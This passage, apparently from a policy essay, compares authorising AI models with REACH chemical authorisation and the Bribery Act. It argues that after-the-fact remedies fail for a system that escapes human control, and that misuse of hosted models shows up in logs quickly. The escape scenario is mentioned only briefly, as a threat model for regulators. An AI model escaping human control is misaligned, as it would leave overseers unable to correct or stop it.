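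The harms differ most of all. A wrongly authorised carcinogen may kill many workers, but the number is limited, and officials can withdraw the substance while most people are still unharmed. The Court could leave the chromium authorisation in force for a year because another year of use would not cause a catastrophe. A defence after the event likewise assumes that a court, a defendant and enough money to pay will still exist. These assumptions are reasonable for most misuse of a hosted model but not for a system that escapes human control, so we can learn little about such a system from REACH or the Bribery Act.

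Some differences make the AI regulator's job easier. Lung cancer may appear 20 years after exposure, whereas a company that hosts a model can find misuse in its logs within days and cut off the account at once. Officials could learn from a limited release much faster than from a limited use of chromium. They would also have only a few applicants, while REACH had 346 by the end of 2020, so a backlog should be easier to avoid. However, each applicant they refused would be one of the richest companies in the world.
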